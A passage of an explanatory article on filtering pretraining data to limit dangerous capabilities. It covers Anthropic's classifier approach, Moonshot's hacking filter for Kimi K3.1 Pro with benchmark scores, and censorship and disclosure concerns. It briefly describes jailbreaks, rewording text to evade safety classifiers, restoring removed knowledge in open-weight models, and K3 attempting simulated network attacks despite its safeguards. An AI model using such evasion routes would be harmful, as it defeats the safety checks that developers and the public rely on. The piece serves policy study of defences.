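Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. He wrote that Anthropic had also tried to filter data of this kind, but that doing so hadn't given enough assurance. He left open whether filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, or papers on how developers monitor and control their models.

Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor the user's input and the model's output and block harmful content. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company says it trained the first version on artificial examples and concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Wei's main argument for classifiers is that Anthropic can update them easily when someone finds a new jailbreak. Correcting a filter's mistake may mean retraining the whole model. But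 classifiers protect only models that the developer runs itself, so Wei's argument is much weaker for open-weight releases.

O'Brien welcomed the account but listed what it left out. He asked:

- how much dangerous ability fell compared with neighbouring legitimate knowledge;
- whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering;
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects;
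- whether it had tried to restore lost legitimate knowledge with further training on safe text;
- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts;
- whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

The answers could change the conclusion, because a careful filter that replaces what it removes with related text might preserve much more of a model's scientific knowledge than a crude one. Several of Wei's reasons are also forecasts, including the claims about tools and about how much science Anthropic would have had to remove.

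Wei's account doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because a filter can remove a third of a model's knowledge and still leave too much. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50, and a filter always cuts its score by a third. The filter would lower one model's score from 60 to 40, which is below the danger level, but would lower a later model's score from 90 to 60, which is still above it.

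A participant in the online discussion of Wei's post described a similar history. This person said Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, to keep the model below the ability level at which the company's own rules require stricter safeguards, but could not conclude that it had succeeded. Anthropic then reportedly judged that keeping later models below that level would take too much biology and chemistry out of the data. This account is second-hand, but it would explain why a real reduction was not enough for Anthropic.

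O'Brien and Wei were also considering different kinds of models. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* left a small model with roughly the biology knowledge it would have had without filtering, as measured by school and college questions. Anthropic sells its models partly for scientific research, where customers want expertise well beyond that level. A filter that barely lowers scores on O'Brien's tests could still remove knowledge that a research biologist would pay for.

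Researchers could get better evidence by filtering the training data for models of several sizes in the same way and measuring how the effect changes with size. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, wanted to do this but lacked the computing power. Anthropic could probably settle much of the disagreement by publishing experiments it may already have run.

### Moonshot's filter for hacking

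Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. The Indian Express reported that the company had removed hacking-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot said it had kept the model's general coding skills and did not want to release parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

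On the company's private test of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the model solved 81.0% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The measures reduced the number of problems solved by about a tenth and doubled the share failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

The difference may be even smaller for an attacker who can try again. If every attempt on every problem had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic about the filter, because the model would probably fail some problems however often it tried. A harder test might also show a wider gap, since a model that already solves 90.5% of the problems has little room to score higher.

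The way Moonshot built K3.1 Pro may explain why the effect was small. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot gave the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, a large amount of further reinforcement learning. If Moonshot did not filter K3's original pretraining data, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts partway through pretraining, and Moonshot may have started filtering only after pretraining had ended.

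Hacking is also hard to filter out while keeping programming, because the skills overlap. The test measured whether the model could carry out an attack, which requires reading code, using software tools and correcting mistakes, all of which a model can practise on harmless tasks. Moonshot's comparison covers only hacking, so it doesn't show whether the filter made the model worse at ordinary programming or at finding security weaknesses to repair them.

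The table shows three hacking tests from the results IT之家 published. The last is Moonshot's private test. A dash means the results include no score.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
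| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

These scores are consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. K3.1 Pro is behind the leading closed models on both tests that include them, and behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the test that includes it. Without the safety measures, it would have been ahead of DeepSeek's model. Even with the filter, K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open-weight model. O'Brien, who now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models, called the results fairly weak and pointed out that the headlines had missed this.

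Moonshot published the parameters in early November, as it had promised. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence allows people to modify and redistribute the model, so anyone who restored the missing ability could share the result. Restoring it would take serious equipment, since IT之家 estimates that the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for a home computer.

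Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures when it announced the model, and no outside test of its hacking ability seems to have appeared since. Government institutes in Britain and the United States did test Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

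The same institutes could now run these tests on K3.1 Pro and fine-tune it on hacking tasks to see how quickly it improves. But to repeat Moonshot's comparison, they would need the company to give them the version without the safety measures.

### Official assessments and rules

Official assessments of filtering are favourable but cautious. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call filtering an effective defence against some unwanted capabilities and a promising way to make open-weight models harder to tamper with. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, gives more attention to the difficulties. Developers can hardly be sure they have removed every harmful document from large training datasets, and limiting a model's abilities can conflict with their commercial aims. The update gives the example of programming,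 which is valuable to customers but also useful for attacks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers share filters for the worst material, such as instructions for biological weapons and images of child sexual abuse. Such filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from training on this content. Rival companies and countries could therefore cooperate without giving up an advantage.

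Developers would probably find it easiest to agree on a filter limited to explicit weapons instructions. If Wei's experience is typical, however, such a filter will only modestly affect what models can do. Developers would find it harder to agree on removing dual-use science, because a company that kept it would have the better model for biologists.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models. The code is voluntary and does not prescribe a particular filter for weapons-related text. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of tools that find software weaknesses. If the draft becomes law, it could give Chinese developers of open-weight models a legal reason to filter,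 or it might lead them to withhold the models.

At a hearing with Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026, the MP Sarah Edwards said she did not see why developers had to train models on everything in the world. She suggested that models for public services might need to handle only specific tasks. A model that processes benefit claims does not need virology data, so removing it would not affect users. The trade-off is much harder for a general-purpose model that scientists also use.

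### Can the same tools serve censorship?

Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann object that a classifier that finds documents about making weapons works in much the same way as one that finds criticism of a government. Their paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, covers filtering along with other ways of controlling models. They point out that word lists can remove particular facts or events, that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints, and that better language models are making such classifiers easier to build.

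Their evidence comes mainly from China, where regulations since 2023 have required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" text from their training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. The Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* has also developed a collection of approved training text.

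Developers can also reproduce censorship unintentionally by collecting the text that remains online after government censorship. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese. This probably happened because government control had shaped much of the Chinese text available for training.

Governments that want to censor AI have easier methods than filtering. They can ban foreign models, as China has done, or require companies to train their models to refuse and to block certain answers. These measures take much less computing power than training a new model, and officials can change them when a new subject becomes sensitive. Safety research on filtering therefore seems unlikely to have given governments an ability they lacked.

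Filtering could still make censorship harder to get around. Users can sometimes get a model to discuss a forbidden subject by rewording the question, but rewording doesn't help if the model never learned about the subject. They could paste in the missing information, just as an attacker could supply a removed paper, but people living under censorship may not have it or know it exists.

Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they propose that developers disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and that users have competing models to choose from. A developer can also answer the objection by filtering only a narrow category of content and publishing the criteria for removing a document. A filter for methods of making weapons is much easier to defend than one for "harmful content".

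A narrowly targeted filter may be less effective. Anthropic found that narrow filters had little effect, and Wei expected an effective one to remove a lot of useful science. A developer who wants better results will be tempted to widen the definition of what to remove, and each extension makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether material was left out for safety or for the developer's convenience. Published criteria help only if someone can check that the filter follows them.

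Auditors could check whether a filter removed political text by reading a random sample of the removed documents. If they read 300 and found nothing political, they could be 95% confident that political text made up less than about 1% of the removed documents, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But the word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged roughly 35 million documents, and 1% of that is 350,000, which could easily include everything in the corpus about one protest or dissident. Auditors would also need to search the removed text for particular names and events, and to ask the finished model about them.

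Ball and Hackemann suggest building standard tests for suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. Such tests could show that a model has no information about an event. On their own, they couldn't show whether a filter had removed that information or the original data had contained little of it.

### Why developers can't publish everything

Publishing everything a filter removed would be the simplest way to prove what it does. If the filter removes text about weapons, though, publishing that text would also give attackers a collection of hazardous material and save them most of the work of restoring the knowledge to a model.

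Releasing a filter can also be hazardous. If a developer released its classifier, anyone could run it over new web pages and keep the pages it scored as most hazardous. People could also reword harmful text until the classifier missed it, then publish it for future models to learn from. A word list reveals less, but a novice could still use a list of specialised terms to learn what to look for.

The table sets out what a developer could disclose about a weapons filter.

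| Information | What outsiders could check | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the target | Whether the stated aim is narrow | Low if it names subjects rather than methods |
| Share of text removed, by subject and language | Whether the filter removes much more than its target | Low |
| Scores with and without the filter | How much the filter changes the model | Low for proxy tests |
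| Word list | Whether it includes unrelated or political terms | May point to important methods or materials |
| Trained classifier | How it rates any text they choose | Can help people find hazardous text or evade the filter |
| Removed documents | Exactly what the filter removed | Provides text for restoring the knowledge |

Few developers publish the first three, although doing so would not help attackers much. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that the industry is wrong to claim its datasets are too large for anyone to know what they contain. A developer that has run a classifier over its whole corpus can at least count what the classifier flagged.

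The other three items are better shared with auditors who agree to keep them confidential. The shared filters proposed in the Singapore Consensus would need similar protection, because the classifier could leak from any company that received a copy.
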